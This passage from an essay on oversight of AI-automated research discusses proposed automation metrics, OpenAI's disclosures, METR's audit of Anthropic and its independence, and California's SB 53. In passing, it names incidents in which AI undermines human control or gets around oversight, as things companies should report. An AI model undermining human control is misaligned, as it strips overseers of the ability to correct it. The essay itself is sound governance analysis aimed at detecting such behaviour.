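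If the company would hide harmless evidence only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 90%. Companies have strong commercial reasons to hide a lot of harmless material, so the smaller rise is more accurate for Anthropic. A company with nothing alarming to hide would also benefit from redacting as little as possible, because people would then have less reason to suspect that it was hiding something alarming.

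### Publishing measurements

One remedy is for companies to publish regular figures on how much of their research AI does. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen measures, some for companies to track internally and others to report confidentially to governments. Outsiders could estimate a few from public sources. The table lists six of the fourteen.

| Measure | What a change might reveal | Who would collect or see it |
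|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still check AI's work | Companies |
| Number of researchers | Whether a company needs fewer people for the same research | Companies, outside estimates |
| How computing power is divided | Whether safety research gets its share | Companies, governments, outside estimates |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips | Whether AI is replacing staff | Companies, governments |
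| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still set the direction | Companies, governments |
| Incidents in which AI undermines human control | Whether agents can be trusted with more | Companies, governments |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and that the measures are most useful together. For example, a company might let AI make more high-stakes decisions simply because its AI has improved, but the change would be worrying if people were also finding more defects in the AI's work. Some measures also take much more work than others. Counting researchers is easy, but rechecking past work to find how many errors reviewers missed takes a lot of skilled time.

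OpenAI has published some data of this kind. Researchers who worked on its September figures argued that recursive self-improvement would by default be visible only inside a few companies, and asked other developers to publish data too. In November OpenAI published a second set, covering the use of agents and its cost relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time, the number of experiments and a version of the capabilities index. These overlap with several of the March proposals. But the publication has no section on incidents in which AI undermined control or on AI's part in high-stakes decisions, which would be more informative about danger. Companies that choose their own measures can report how fast research is moving and leave out how well they oversee it.

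Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could publish totals for the whole industry when individual figures are too sensitive. This protects trade secrets, but it works less well when there are so few companies. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace while the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 20%, and the public might miss the speed-up that the figures were meant to reveal. With only two companies in the total, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. Rivals could therefore learn more from an industry average than the public does. Publishing totals would work better if a government also saw the separate figures and could act on them.

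### Letting outsiders in

Measurements help only if they are accurate, and outside assessors can check whether they are. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows why this is worth doing. METR caught the miscounted survey answer, and wrote that it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion on the report's evidence alone (METR, 2026). It accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared.

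Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated somebody at the audited firm would generally have a conflict of interest.

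Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's publications in November are partial evidence against it. METR called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold, and a compliant auditor would not write that about a company preparing to sell its shares. But METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. So the objection about authority still holds. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it did drop the check on computing power. An assessor that can lose its access has to decide which complaints are worth the risk, and readers don't learn about the complaints it withholds.

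The staffing problem looks easier to solve, though finding independent assessors may be hard. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take eight or nine people all year round, which is very few for an industry of this size. But they would need to understand frontier research, and many people who do have worked for the companies, hope to, or have friends there. Independence rules as strict as those for accountants might exclude almost everyone qualified to do the job.

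Amodei's proposal to give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access would help with the delay, since they could notice a change before a report came out. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares them, also have legal authority. Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress use its own legal authority to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports this as a way for legislators to read METR's assessment without the redactions. A subpoena could obtain evidence that a company won't share voluntarily, but the evidence would come from one point in time and, in a field moving this fast, would soon be out of date.

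### What the rules require for internal models

California's SB 53 deals with unreleased models directly. As signed in September 2025, it requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. Companies may remove trade secrets from the published documents, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements resemble METR's deal with Anthropic, except that a company can't withdraw from the law.

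The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models before releasing it on the European market. A company may therefore not have to report on a model it uses only internally.

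Neither text, in its 2025 form, requires a company to publish how much AI is speeding up its research. Both are mainly about whether a model is dangerous. A developer could honestly report that its current models are safe enough without telling the authorities that it expects far more capable ones within months.

Federal law may also override state law. A leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill would have overridden a good deal of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. A single national rule would be simpler for companies to follow, but the public would learn less about internal models if the rule required less disclosure about them than California does.

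### What rivals would learn

Anything a company discloses to the public also reaches its competitors. They might copy a method, or they might learn that a rival is close behind and cut corners, as the teams do in the race model when they know more about one another. These risks are greater for some disclosures than for others.

Anthropic's private remark that it had plausibly passed a factor of 2 contains no method that a competitor could use to train a better model. Anthropic also had the right to redact it from METR's publications in November and didn't, so by then it evidently didn't consider the remark too sensitive to share. Keeping secrets from rivals is therefore a poor excuse for leaving it out of the public version in August. A range, such as "between 1.5 and 2.5 times", would have informed the public and given competitors little they could use.

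Companies use secrecy to keep their work from competitors, but it probably hides more from the public. Researchers move between companies, as Jacob Coxon did before resigning from the industry, and even those who reveal no secrets bring a sense of what is possible. A rival's engineers can also test each new release closely and guess how its makers built it.

Evidence about bottlenecks is the difficult case. A list of what is slowing Anthropic's research down would help the public judge whether the acceleration will last, but a competitor could learn from it which problems the leader considers worth solving, and perhaps which it has already solved. The company's objection is strong here, and it seems better to let assessors or a government see the evidence in confidence than to publish it.

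Even that has a drawback, because governments compete too. Officials who read the full evidence might decide that automated research is moving too fast to leave unregulated, or they might equally decide that whoever leads it will dominate everyone else, and order the companies to hurry and tell the public less.
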